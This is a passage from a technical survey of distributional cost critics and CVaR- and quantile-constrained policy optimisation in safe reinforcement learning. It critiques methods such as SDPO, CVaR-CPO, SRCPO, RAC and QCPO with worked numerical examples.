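| Isotonisation | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sorting | 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

Isotonisation gives a tail average at least as high as that of the unsorted atoms and at most as high as that given by sorting. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend isotonisation for nearly flat curves and sorting for steep ones. In their simulations, sorting reduced the error by up to 4 per cent more than isotonisation did. A cost critic may need both methods, since its quantile curve can be flat at zero in safe states and steep in the tail in dangerous states.

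The gap between the sorted and unsorted CVaR is also an easily computed diagnostic. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that sorting makes no difference in large samples when the fitted curve converges to an increasing one, so a gap that stays large as data accumulate suggests a badly specified network.

### Critics that cannot cross

Another approach builds the order into the network. The network of Zhou, Wang and Feng computes its atoms as follows:

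1. A softmax layer produces M positive shares that add up to 1.
2. A running sum turns the shares into an increasing sequence that ends at 1.
3. The network multiplies the sequence by a scale that cannot be negative and adds an offset. Both depend on the state and the action.

The top atom is always the scale plus the offset. This design may be a weakness in a cost critic, because the scale comes from a function that outputs zero for all negative inputs. If the scale reaches zero at some state, all atoms there are equal, and targets from that state can move only the offset. The spread can then recover only through training on other states.

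Even if an IQN's outputs increase within each set of sampled fractions, outputs from two different sets may still cross. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues therefore use a linear spline. The network predicts a starting value and 32 non-negative increments at fixed fractions from 0.001 to 0.999, and straight lines connect the resulting points.

The spline overestimates the integral of a convex curve, whereas the midpoint rule underestimates it, because straight lines between points on the curve lie above it. If the points were the exact quantiles of the exponential, and the curve were flat above 0.999, the spline would give a CVaR of 3.56 at ε = 0.1 instead of 3.30. Training fits the whole curve rather than the points alone, so it should reduce this error. Most of the error comes from the last segment, from 0.969 to 0.999, so extra points there would also help.

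A network can also be built to be monotone in τ. *Learning Policies through Quantile Regression* (2019), which concerns policies rather than critics, does this with positive weights and non-decreasing activation functions. With positive weights, ordinary ReLU activations would allow only convex curves, so the hidden layers also include a concave version. A softer option, used in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to penalise the network whenever its output at τ + 0.05 is below its output at τ. The risk measure is then computed by the midpoint rule. The penalty discourages crossing but does not rule it out, because the curve can dip and recover within a distance of 0.05.

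The measured benefits are in game scores. *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Wang and Feng, 2020) reports higher mean and median scores than QR-DQN across 57 Atari games, with 200 atoms in both. The NeurIPS meta-review left open a concern about how accurately the paper had reproduced the baseline, but considered the head-to-head comparison fair. On 55 games, the spline network of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues averaged 1,724 per cent of human performance, against 1,207 per cent for an improved IQN. Its median was lower, at 212 per cent against 224, so the gain in the mean came from large improvements on some games.

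These scores provide little evidence about CVaR. Reordering a fixed set of atoms leaves their mean unchanged, so an agent that acts on the mean can benefit only if the constraint improves training. The closest evidence on the tail comes from Zhou, Wang and Feng's experiments, in which the exploration bonus depends on the spread of the upper half of the atoms. In one state of the game Montezuma's Revenge, crossing inflated this spread for the worse of two actions, and the bonus then favoured that action. This is only one example, and the agent was off-policy. None of these experiments compares a critic's CVaR with observed returns.

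### Averaging over start states or pooling them

The atoms at a start state describe episodes that begin there. When start states vary, as in navigation tasks with random goal positions, the algorithm can compute a CVaR for each start state and average the results, or it can pool all episodes and compute one CVaR.

Suppose two start states are equally likely, and episodes always cost 0 from one and 10 from the other. The individual CVaRs are 0 and 10, so their average is 5. In the pooled distribution, half of all episodes cost 10, so the CVaR is 10 for any ε up to 0.5. With a limit of 6, a policy can therefore satisfy the averaged constraint even though half of all its episodes cost 10.

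The averaged form is never above the pooled one, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises over a threshold η, and the averaged form does this separately for each start state while the pooled form uses a single η for all of them. The two are equal when one threshold is optimal for every start state.

Zhang and Weng's algorithm, SDPO, constrains the averaged form. They call it the more conservative choice, but they compare it with the CVaR of the mean, not the pooled CVaR. The CVaR of the mean is the CVaR of the average cost when one independent episode runs from each start state, so high costs in some episodes are partly offset by low costs in others. The following values are for ε = 0.1.

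| Two equally likely start states | Average of CVaRs | CVaR of the mean | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always costs 0, the other 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each costs 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |

Their inequality is correct, as the second row shows. But a limit on the worst tenth of episodes applies to the pooled CVaR, and the averaged form is less conservative than that.

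Limiting the CVaR at every start state does not guarantee that the CVaR over all episodes stays within the same limit either. Suppose that there are two equally likely start states. One leads to a cost of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, while the other always leads to a cost of 10. At ε = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 10. In the pooled distribution, the worst tenth consists of the 0.5 per cent of episodes that cost 100 and another 9.5 per cent that cost 10, so the pooled CVaR is 14.5. Yang and colleagues define safety by a limit on the CVaR at every visited state and action. A policy can fail this requirement because of a rare dangerous state that hardly affects the CVaR at the start.

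The pooled CVaR is easy to compute from atoms. With 30 sampled start states and ten atoms each, the algorithm averages the largest 30 of the 300 values. An IQN needs outputs from the whole range of fractions at each start state, because more than the worst tenth of a dangerous state's outcomes can fall in the pooled tail. In the first example, the pooled tail consists entirely of episodes from the costly state and contains a fifth of that state's episodes.

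### Discounted critics and undiscounted limits

A safety limit usually applies to an episode's total cost, but a critic trained with γ below 1 predicts a discounted cost return. If costs are never negative, discounting can only lower each episode's cost, and therefore the CVaR across episodes. Even if the critic's quantiles are perfect, the CVaR computed from them can then be below the limit when the CVaR of the total cost is above it.

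Rescaling the limit works only if costs arrive at a steady rate. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0.025 per step has a total cost of 25 and, at γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of 2.5. A limit of 25 on the total cost then corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5. But if every episode instead has a single cost of 50 at step 500, its discounted cost is 0.33, so it meets the rescaled limit even though its total cost is twice the original limit.

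Discounting can also change which episodes form the tail. If half of all episodes incur a cost of 10 at the first step and the other half incur a cost of 50 at step 500, the undiscounted CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 50, from the late costs, while the discounted CVaR is 10, from the early ones. An algorithm that lowers the discounted CVaR would therefore reduce the early costs rather than the larger late ones.

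Published work uses both discounted and undiscounted costs. Zhang and Weng express the probability of reaching a bad state as an undiscounted cost of 1, but the critic update in their pseudocode includes γ, so it matches that formulation only at γ = 1. Yang and colleagues constrain a discounted CVaR but plot the average undiscounted cost per episode against the safety threshold, so the plot cannot show whether the policy met the CVaR limit.

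When episodes have limited length, the direct fix is to train the cost critic with γ = 1 on full returns and include the remaining time in the state. The critic's atoms then predict the same total cost that the constraint limits. The targets are noisier, however, because costs late in the episode count in full.

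## Policy updates that constrain the critic's CVaR directly

To constrain the critic's CVaR, the algorithm needs both the value of the CVaR and its gradient. The value shows how close the policy is to the limit ℓ, and the gradient shows how to change the policy's parameters to lower the CVaR. The gradient is harder to obtain because the critic predicts costs under the current policy, not how they would change under a different policy.

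### Barrier, multiplier and trust region

Let J be the estimated reward objective. A log barrier adds a term that falls steeply as the CVaR approaches the limit, so the algorithm maximises

J + (1/k) · ln(ℓ − CVaR)

where a larger k makes the barrier weaker until the policy is very close to the limit. A Lagrangian method maximises

J − λ · (CVaR − ℓ)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the estimated CVaR is above ℓ. A trust-region method maximises J subject to two conditions on the parameter change Δ, where g is the gradient of the CVaR:

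CVaR + g · Δ ≤ ℓ, and KL divergence ≤ δ

When the constraint affects the update, Lagrangian, trust-region and barrier methods all subtract a multiple of the CVaR gradient from the reward gradient. A Lagrangian method sets this multiple from past violations, while a trust-region method solves for it at each update. A barrier method uses 1/(k(ℓ − CVaR)), where ℓ is the CVaR limit and k is the barrier parameter. With ℓ = 25 and k = 20, the multiple is 0.01 at a CVaR of 20, 0.05 at 24 and 0.5 at 24.9.

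The methods differ most when the CVaR estimate is above the limit. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ. If no policy within the trust region meets the limit, CPO and similar methods switch to a recovery step designed only to lower the constraint value. The barrier is undefined above the limit because it would need the logarithm of a negative number. Its gradient formula still gives a result, but with the wrong sign. At a CVaR of 26, the multiple is −0.05, so the update would raise the CVaR further. A barrier implementation therefore needs a separate rule for estimates above the limit, which noise could produce even when the true CVaR is below it.

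### SDPO's critics and barrier

Zhang and Weng's SDPO extends interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which puts a log barrier on average costs. SDPO replaces the average with any differentiable risk measure, including CVaR. It trains one IQN critic for the reward return and one for each constrained quantity, with 128 quantile fractions in the experiments. For the reward part, it uses ordinary PPO and computes advantages from the means of the learned distributions.

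After each critic update, SDPO computes the risk measure at the start states and updates the policy with the gradient of the barrier objective. The pseudocode has no rule for when the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Zhang and Weng require a safe initial policy, such as one that keeps the robot still, but the estimate can still exceed the limit later in training.

They prove that solving the barrier problem exactly, instead of the constrained problem, loses at most 1/k of the PPO objective per constraint, or 0.05 at k = 20. The theorem assumes exact risk values and does not bound violations of the limit. It also requires the Lagrangian to have a unique stationary point, which it generally lacks for a neural network policy because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy.

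### What remains of the gradient

For an average cost, the policy gradient theorem gives the gradient as an average over all visited states and actions, so it includes the effect of late actions as well as early ones. CVaR is not linear in the cost distribution, so the theorem does not apply directly. Zhang and Weng instead connect the actor network to the cost critic and differentiate the critic's CVaR through this connection.

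They describe the result as the exact gradient. It is the exact gradient of the critic's output when the critic's weights are held fixed. But those weights also depend on the policy, because the policy generated the training data, and automatic differentiation omits this dependence.

The paper also recommends a critic that takes only the state as input. That input doesn't depend on the actor, so the derivative of the critic's CVaR with respect to the actor's own weights is zero. The barrier then has no effect on the policy, however close the CVaR is to the limit. It is not entirely clear which version the paper used, because the critic in its pseudocode takes an action as input.

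If the actor and critic share layers, as they did in the stock-trading experiment, the derivative with respect to the shared weights is not zero. But following it changes the features so that the critic predicts a better CVaR, which can happen without the agent's behaviour becoming any safer.

A critic that also takes the action as input gives a useful but incomplete gradient. At the start state, the gradient measures the effect of changing the first action while all later actions still come from the old policy. Suppose the first action has no effect on cost, and the second action is, with probability 0.05, a shortcut that costs 10. At ε = 0.1 the CVaR is 5, and lowering the probability to 0.04 would reduce it to 4. The gradient through the first action is zero, so the update misses this improvement.

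Retraining the critic on the next batch does not solve the problem, because the gradient of the CVaR estimate still covers only the first action. If the policy's later actions become riskier, the new estimate rises and the barrier puts more weight on this same gradient.

The algorithm could instead sum such gradients over every visited state. This would include later actions, but it would reduce the CVaR of the remaining cost from each state, not the CVaR of the whole episode's cost. Suppose the VaR at the start is 50. A further cost of 5 adds to the tail if the episode has already cost 50, but not if it has cost nothing. A critic that takes only the current state as input cannot distinguish the two cases.

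### What SDPO's experiments constrained

Zhang and Weng tested CVaR limits only on reward. Their first test used random decision processes with 1,000 states, 10 actions and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 0.1-CVaR of the discounted reward had to be at least 51. Over 10 runs, SDPO and an earlier Lagrangian method both converged to this level, but SDPO converged faster. The Lagrangian method had no critic, so SDPO may have been faster because it had a critic rather than because that critic was distributional.

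The tail in this test is probably mild. An episode lasts 100 steps, so its discounted reward is a sum of many small terms and can't exceed about 63. The constraint also applies to the same reward that the agent maximises, so many changes that improve the average also improve the tail. A cost limit, by contrast, usually conflicts with reward.

In the second test, agents traded nine stocks at 2019 closing prices, without transaction costs. The CVaR of the return had to be at least 0, at tail levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All agents made a profit over 10 runs, and the SDPO agents eventually earned more than unconstrained PPO. The paper plots only the average of the three SDPO constraint curves because they were similar, so the plot does not show whether the strictest limit held.

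The initial policy in this test held only cash, whose return is exactly 0, so it lies on the limit. The barrier is undefined there, and the theorem requires a solution strictly inside the limit. A portfolio strictly inside the limit would need a positive average return even in its worst outcomes.

In Safety Gym, SDPO constrained the expected cost. In the main task, a point robot had to reach goals while keeping its expected total cost from touching fragile vases to at most 25. SDPO, IPO and a projection-based method stayed within this limit over 10 runs, but CPO did not. A harder task also limited the probability of entering a hazard, which is another expected cost, to 0.1. SDPO met the hazard limit and converged faster than IPO on the vase limit, although it used a stronger barrier for the vase limit (k = 40 against 60).

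These limits are linear in the cost distribution, so the ordinary policy gradient theorem applies and SDPO does not need the connection from actor to critic. The results support using distributional critics for average costs, but the experiments do not test a CVaR limit on cost or the gradient that SDPO would use for one.

### CVaR-CPO and the extended state

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula offers another way to obtain the gradient. For a fixed threshold η, the constraint becomes

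η + (1/ε) · E[(C − η)⁺] ≤ ℓ

The only part that depends on the policy is an expected value, so the ordinary policy gradient theorem applies again. The state must include the cost accumulated so far, as in the critic of Chow and colleagues. The gradient then accounts for the effect of every action in the episode.

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024) also use an extended state in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CVaR-CPO, turns a bound on the difference in CVaR-related performance between two policies into a trust-region problem and solves for the update with a Lagrangian. A distributional cost critic estimates the CVaR-related value function from quantiles. Zhang and colleagues report that the method met its safety constraints on control tasks, with performance comparable to most safe reinforcement learning methods.

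Bounds of this kind can be very loose. For the average-cost limit in CPO, Tangri and Calliess give the largest possible overshoot after one update as

√(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)² · α

where α is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy at any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of α is 1,400. An advantage of 0.1 at a single state would therefore allow an overshoot of 140. A similar bound for CVaR at a fixed threshold could be larger still by a factor of 1/ε, because the constraint divides the excess cost by ε. The CPO bound also ignores critic error.

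Tangri and Calliess ran CVaR-CPO as a baseline for their mean-and-variance method, which is based on Cantelli's inequality. They also included CPPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO with a CVaR constraint, from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022). CPPO had no distributional critic in this comparison. They used a tail level of 0.02 and 30 seeds per method. The table gives the average share of episodes in the second half of training that exceeded the cost limit and, in brackets, the share of seeds that kept this rate at or below 2 per cent.

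| Environment | CVaR-CPO | CPPO | Cantelli method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.8% (0%) | 4.8% (3%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| PointGoal | 1.5% (87%) | 4.5% (47%) | 1.1% (87%) |
| IcyLake | 2.0% (53%) | 35.4% (0%) | 1.6% (87%) |

A violation rate above 2 per cent means that the VaR, and therefore the CVaR, is above the limit. So CVaR-CPO violated its constraint for at least part of the measured period in every EcoAnt seed and nearly half the IcyLake seeds. The PointGoal seeds that kept the rate below 2 per cent may still have had a CVaR above the limit, but the comparison cannot settle this because it did not measure how far costs exceeded the limit.

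CVaR-CPO had fewer violations than CPPO in all three environments. The distributional critic may have helped, but the two methods also update the policy differently. CVaR-CPO earned more reward than the Cantelli method (123 against 81 on EcoAnt and 0.93 against 0.67 on IcyLake), so part of the Cantelli method's safety came from a more conservative policy.

The tail was hard to estimate by any method in this setting. On EcoAnt, each update used 100 steps from each of 20 parallel environments. If each environment supplied one complete episode, an average of only 0.4 episodes per update would fall in the worst 2 per cent. The distributional critic was also small, with 64 units per hidden layer compared with 256 in the networks that all methods shared.

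### Spectral risk and a choice of thresholds

CVaR is a spectral risk measure. These measures average all quantiles with weights that never fall as costs rise. CVaR gives the worst ε fraction of outcomes a weight of 1/ε and the rest zero. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduces spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), which can constrain any spectral risk measure. SRCPO comes from the same group as SDAC.

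For CVaR, SRCPO splits the problem into an inner problem, which finds the best policy for a fixed threshold η, and an outer problem, which searches for the threshold whose policy earns the most reward. CVaR needs only one threshold, while general spectral measures need several.

With exact expectations, a poor threshold can only make the constraint stricter, since the CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds. In the exponential example at ε = 0.1, where the true CVaR is 3.30, a threshold of 2 gives 3.35 and a threshold of 3 gives 3.50. By contrast, averaging a critic's top atoms loosens the constraint when the critic underestimates the tail.

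SRCPO's state contains the accumulated cost and the current discount weight γᵗ. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of the remaining cost, from which the algorithm computes the expected excess over η. An action's risk advantage is its value minus the state's value, divided by γᵗ. Kim and colleagues prove that the difference in constraint value between two policies equals the new policy's average risk advantage divided by 1 − γ. The gradient therefore includes the actions at every visited state, unlike SDPO's gradient, which is taken at the start state.

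Which atoms matter depends on the cost so far. Suppose η = 10, there is no discounting, and the ten atoms at some state are six zeros followed by 1, 2, 4 and 8:

- If the episode has cost 0 so far, no atom takes the total above 10, so the expected excess is 0.
- If it has cost 7, the atoms at 4 and 8 exceed the remaining 3 by 1 and 5. The expected excess is 0.6, which contributes 6 to the constraint after division by ε = 0.1.
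- If it has cost 10, every positive atom adds to the excess, and its expected value is the critic's mean of 1.5.

Errors in the upper atoms are therefore most harmful before an episode reaches the threshold. After that, only the mean matters.

The policy update uses natural gradients, which measure each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. While the policy meets all constraints, the update follows the reward gradient with a small correction for them. When the policy violates a constraint, the update mainly follows the gradient that reduces the violation.

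Kim and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy for a fixed threshold. The theorem requires:

- a finite number of actions and extended states, with separate policy parameters for each combination;
- at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin;
- step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

The theorem assumes the update uses exact constraint values and gradients, so its guarantee does not cover critic error. The finite-state condition is also restrictive, because the accumulated cost and discount weight can take infinitely many values in an infinite-horizon task. A task with a finite horizon and a finite set of possible costs would satisfy it.

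The outer problem may have several local optima, so SRCPO learns a probability distribution over thresholds instead of following a gradient. Kim and colleagues prove that this search also finds an optimal threshold in the tabular setting. They say earlier methods guaranteed only local convergence, even for CVaR.

The SRCPO paper reports that, on continuous control tasks with one or more constraints, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the risk-constrained methods that met the limits in all tasks. The convergence proof does not explain these results, because the experiments used neural networks and a learned critic.

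### A policy that knows how costly the episode has been

Including the accumulated cost also allows policies that take more risk when the agent has incurred little cost than when it is near the limit. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures this benefit in a small ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15. At ε = 0.1, the best policy that depends only on the state earns 9.40, while the best one that also depends on past cost earns 13.93. When the limit applies to the average cost instead, both earn 15.

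The RAC algorithm gives the policy a quantile level instead of the accumulated cost. A level of 0.9 means that the episode has accumulated more cost than about 90 per cent of episodes had at that point. To find this level, RAC trains a backward critic on the distribution of past costs. The critic's target for a step is that step's cost plus its prediction for the previous step, whereas an ordinary critic uses its prediction for the next step.

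The backward critic must be invertible, so that the algorithm can enter a known cost and obtain its quantile level. Its neural version has the form

past cost at level ν = A(s, a) · cos(πν) + B(s, a)

where networks compute A and B. This makes the inverse easy to calculate, but it fixes the shape of the distribution. At every state, the most likely values are at the two ends of the range. The form cannot represent a large share of zero costs together with a long upper tail. Nor does it force the predicted cost to rise with ν, because A can be positive or negative.

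A second critic, an ordinary IQN that takes the action as input, predicts the future cost. RAC then applies a constraint at every visited state. If the past cost is at level ν, the constraint limits the sum

past cost at level ν + future cost at level (1 − ν + τ)

for the fractions τ that count towards the risk measure and are no greater than ν. The first term is exceeded with probability at most 1 − ν and the second with probability at most ν − τ. The total therefore exceeds the sum with probability at most 1 − τ, whatever the dependence between past and future.

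This argument works for episodes that pass through the given state, but the paper's lemma applies it to all episodes from the start. Suppose half of all episodes move to a safe state and cost 0, and the other half move to a dangerous state and cost 100. At the safe state the sum is 0, although the 0.9-quantile from the start is 100. The constraint at the dangerous state would still detect the risk, so the constraint must hold at both states for the method to work.

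For CVaR at ε = 0.1, only fractions from 0.9 upwards count. If an episode's past cost is at level 0.5, no fraction is both at least 0.9 and at most 0.5, so the constraint does not apply at that state. The formula for the limit, by contrast, makes the constraint too strict. It divides ℓ by the quantile's weight, which is 10 for this CVaR, so an episode limit of 25 becomes 2.5 at each state.

RAC combines the two critics with a Lagrange multiplier and PPO, and empties its buffer after each update. Yang and colleagues prove that if an update changes every action probability by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, the resulting CVaR is at most ℓ/(1 − δ) plus an error term. For ℓ = 25 and δ = 0.1, ℓ/(1 − δ) is 27.8. PPO's clipping discourages larger changes but does not rule them out. The error term vanishes as δ shrinks only if the policy also becomes less sensitive to the quantile level, an input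 that RAC adds. The constraint in the theorem uses the true quantiles, not the critics' estimates.

RAC's experiments test a CVaR limit on cost, which SDPO's do not. On two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, Yang and colleagues ran 100 test episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. They compared RAC with WCSAC, an off-policy method that assumes normally distributed costs.

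| Task at ε = 0.1 | RAC: tail cost | RAC: reward | WCSAC: tail cost | WCSAC: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 20.0 | −3.7 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 13.0 | −28.8 | 46.2 | 5.1 |

RAC met the limit on both tasks, and also at tail levels of 0.5 and 0.9, but its reward was negative in five of the six settings. Reward in these tasks measures progress towards the goal, so a robot that stayed still would have scored about zero. A state-level limit of 2.5 instead of 25 could explain some of this caution. The low tail costs therefore do not show that RAC's critics estimated the CVaR accurately.

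## Policy updates that use a per-step quantile advantage

SRCPO and RAC handle tail constraints by adding information about past cost to the input of the critic or the policy. Jung and colleagues instead keep PPO's usual form, in which every action has a cost advantage computed from the critic, and derive an approximate advantage for a quantile of the cost return. Quantile constrained policy optimization (QCPO) limits the VaR rather than the CVaR, so the cost return may exceed the limit ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes. They call ε the outage probability.

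### Why a quantile has no ordinary advantage

The policy gradient theorem applies to expected sums of per-step terms, such as the expected cost return. The expected cost return from a state is the average of c + γ × (expected cost return from the next state). The advantages therefore average to zero under the current policy, and adding up the advantages of a new policy's actions gives the exact change in expected cost return.

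The obvious advantage is c + γq(s′) − q(s), where q(s) is the (1−ε)-quantile of the cost return from state s. It does not average to zero, because the quantile of a mixture is not the average of its components' quantiles.

Suppose two equally likely actions cost nothing and lead to states with exponential cost returns, one with mean 1 and the other with mean 3. There is no discount. The 0.9-quantiles of the two states are 2.30 and 6.91, which average 4.61. From the state before them, the probability of a cost above x is

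½ · e^(−x) + ½ · e^(−x/3)

This equals 0.1 at x = 4.94, the true 0.9-quantile. The obvious advantage therefore averages −0.33, and similar errors at later steps could accumulate.

### The density weight and the added cost

QCPO corrects the average by weighting the next states. Let F be the distribution function of the cost return at a state and p its density. Define

z = (q(s) − c)/γ

This is the cost that must still follow for the total to equal q(s). Averaged over actions and next states, the probability of staying at or below z is exactly 1−ε. If each next state's distribution function is close to a straight line between z and q(s′), then

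1 − ε ≈ F(z) + p(z) · (q(s′) − z), with F and p taken at s′

Averaging over next states cancels 1−ε on both sides, and rearranging gives

q(s) ≈ E[ w · (c + γq(s′)) ], with w = p(z at s′) / (γ · p(q(s) at s))

The weight w averages 1. It is large for next states from which the episode is likely to end near the quantile q(s).

To return to an ordinary expected sum, Jung and colleagues move the weight into an added cost:

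c̃ = (w − 1) · (c + γq(s′))

The quantile then behaves approximately like the value function of a task whose per-step cost is c + c̃. Its quantile advantage is

A = c + c̃ + γq(s′) − q(s)

The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current state and action determine the next state. The policy is then the only source of randomness, and each weight applies to an action. With random transitions, the weighting would also distort the environment's transition probabilities, which the policy cannot change.

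The straight-line condition compares the average slope of F near the quantile with its slope at the quantile. The average must lie between 1/(1+b) and 1/(1−b) times the slope at the quantile, for some b below ½, at every point up to a distance R away. R must be large enough to cover the differences between neighbouring states' quantiles. The error in the start-state quantile is then at most

b · R / ((1 − b)(1 − γ))

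With b = 0.1, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 11, while the cost limit in QCPO's experiments is 15.

### Testing the weight on two next states

In the two-state example, the densities at 4.94 are 0.0072 for the state with mean 1 and 0.0643 for the state with mean 3. Dividing by their average gives weights of 0.20 and 1.80. The weighted formula gives

½ · (0.20 × 2.30 + 1.80 × 6.91) ≈ 6.45

The true quantile is 4.94, so the estimate is 31 per cent too high, whereas the plain average of 4.61 is only 7 per cent too low.

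The dynamics here are deterministic if each action always leads to the same state. The straight-line condition fails because, for the state with mean 1, F rises by 0.093 between 2.30 and 4.94, while a line with the slope at 4.94 would rise by only 0.019. The formula therefore gives the safer state too little influence. The stated condition also fails at the preceding state, where R has to be at least 7.8. The average slope between 4.94 and 12.73 is a third of the slope at 4.94, but the condition requires more than two thirds.

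The error shrinks when the next states are similar. With means of 2.5 and 3, the true quantile is 6.34 and the weighted formula gives 6.40. The plain average, 6.33, is still closer, so for exponential tails the weight makes the estimate worse even when the approximation is good.

### What the advantage does to the policy

A policy update depends on the difference between actions, so an error in the quantile itself may matter less. For a change in the current action alone, the exact quantile advantage is

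(1 − ε − F(z)) / p(q(s)), with F taken at s′ and p at s

QCPO approximates this in two ways. The theorem uses w(c + γq(s′)) − q(s), while the implementation also multiplies q(s) by the weight w, giving w(c + γq(s′) − q(s)). Jung and colleagues justify this by noting that both expressions have the same average under the current policy. But the two differ for individual actions, so they give different gradients. The last column below shows the predicted fall in the 0.9-quantile if one percentage point of probability moves to the safer action.

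| Advantage | Action leading to mean 1 | Action leading to mean 3 | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −2.60 | 2.60 | 0.052 |
| Theorem | −4.48 | 7.49 | 0.120 |
| Implementation | −0.53 | 3.54 | 0.041 |
| Implementation, clipped weights | −1.32 | 2.95 | 0.043 |
| No weights | −2.64 | 1.97 | 0.046 |

The implementation's version is much closer to the exact value than the theorem's version is, because it is the straight-line approximation applied to the exact advantage. Leaving out the weights gives an even closer result in this example.

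Jung and colleagues found that the weights varied too much in practice, so they replaced w with 1 + log w and clipped the logarithm to ±0.5, which keeps the weight between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula in their appendix takes both densities from the next state's fitted distribution, whereas the theory takes the denominator from the current state's. If the code follows the appendix, QCPO's weight is close to 1 at every step with zero cost.

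The added cost depends on the policy, but the theory holds it at the old policy's value during an update. A third assumption is that the resulting error is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Jung and colleagues describe this as a continuity condition, but it is much stronger than continuity. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability changes the added cost of the safer action by 0.022 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0002, so the constant must be at least 110. A shift a tenth as large requires a constant ten times larger. No constant works for all shifts unless the added cost does not depend on the policy.

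Holding the added cost fixed also leads to incorrect credit for later actions. Reducing the 0.9-quantile by 1 at the state with mean 3 lowers the quantile at the preceding state by 0.63, but the same reduction at the state with mean 1 lowers it by only 0.11. QCPO's update credits both reductions equally because the agent visits the two states equally often.

### The Weibull tail and its CVaR

The weight requires a density, which a list of atoms does not provide. QCPO therefore fits a Weibull distribution to the upper atoms at each state:

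P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α)

Two network outputs give the scale β and the shape α. An α of 1 gives an exponential tail, and a smaller α gives a heavier one. The quantiles of this distribution satisfy

ln q(τ) = ln β + (1/α) · ln(−ln(1 − τ))

This is a straight line in transformed coordinates, and the network minimises the squared error in ln q(τ). An illustration in the paper shows a fit to the top four atoms, but the experiments used the top eight of 25, at quantile fractions from 0.70 to 0.98.

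QCPO does not compute a CVaR, but the fitted tail implies one. Averaging the quantiles above 1−ε and substituting t = −ln(1−τ) gives

CVaR = (β/ε) ∫ t^(1/α) · e^(−t) dt, with t running from ln(1/ε) to infinity

The integral is the upper incomplete gamma function Γ(1 + 1/α, ln(1/ε)), which standard software computes. For α = 1 the formula reduces to β(1 + ln(1/ε)), which equals 3.30 when β = 1 and ε = 0.1, as in the earlier exponential example. At the same ε, the CVaR is 1.19 times the VaR for α = 2 and 2.25 times the VaR for α = ½.

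A CVaR version of QCPO would also need a CVaR advantage. Averaging the exact quantile advantage over all levels from 1−ε to 1 gives

(1/ε) · ( E[(C − VaR)⁺ after the action] − E[(C − VaR)⁺ on average] )

This is the change in the Rockafellar–Uryasev excess cost, and both expectations could be computed from the fitted Weibull distributions. QCPO's problem with later actions would remain, because the VaR at a later state does not account for cost already incurred.

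### What the fit inherits from the atoms

With 25 exact atoms from an exponential distribution, the Weibull fit gives the correct CVaR of 3.30, while averaging the top atoms gives 3.15. About 30 per cent of this CVaR comes from quantile fractions above 0.98, where the critic has no atoms and the estimate depends entirely on the Weibull shape.

The cost tail may not have the Weibull shape. For the heavier tail used earlier, where costs exceed x with probability 1/x², the true CVaR is 6.32. The Weibull fit gives 5.18, only slightly closer than the 5.09 from averaging the top atoms.

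Biased atoms also bias the fit. If every atom is 10 per cent too low, so are β and the CVaR. If only the top exponential atom is too low, by 20 per cent, the CVaR from eight atoms is 10 per cent too low, about the same relative error as when averaging the top atoms directly. With four atoms, it is 13 per cent too low. The other atoms do little to correct the error because the top one lies furthest out on the transformed scale and so has the most influence on the slope.

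The fit can fail completely when costs are often zero. Suppose 20 per cent of episodes cost 10 and the rest cost nothing, so the true CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 10. Of the eight atoms, five should be 10 and three should be 0. QCPO's critic has an exponential output layer, which cannot produce an exact zero, so suppose it puts the three low atoms at 0.01. These are far below the others on a logarithmic scale, which makes the fitted line very steep and gives a CVaR of about 340. Clipping the weights limits the effect of such a fit on QCPO's policy update, but a CVaR constraint would use the estimate of 340 directly.

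A fitted tail cannot recover costs that bootstrapping has removed. QCPO trains its atoms on one-step targets, so with 25 atoms the projection can erase a cost whose probability is below 2 per cent. A second critic loss matches the mean of the atoms to the observed cost return. This restores some of the missing cost, but its gradient pushes all the atoms equally rather than raising only the top ones.

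The printed quantile loss also compares each atom with the same atom at the next state. This is probably a misprint, because the loss sums over two indices. Taken literally, the printed loss would set the 0.9-quantile in the two-state example to 6.91.

### Extreme-value tails

Extreme value theory offers a more flexible tail. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

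P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is σ, and the shape ξ controls how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0 the tail becomes exponential, and ξ = ½ reproduces the heavier tail above exactly. For a threshold t below the VaR and ξ below 1,

CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ · (VaR − t)) / (1 − ξ)

At ξ = 1 or above, the CVaR is infinite.

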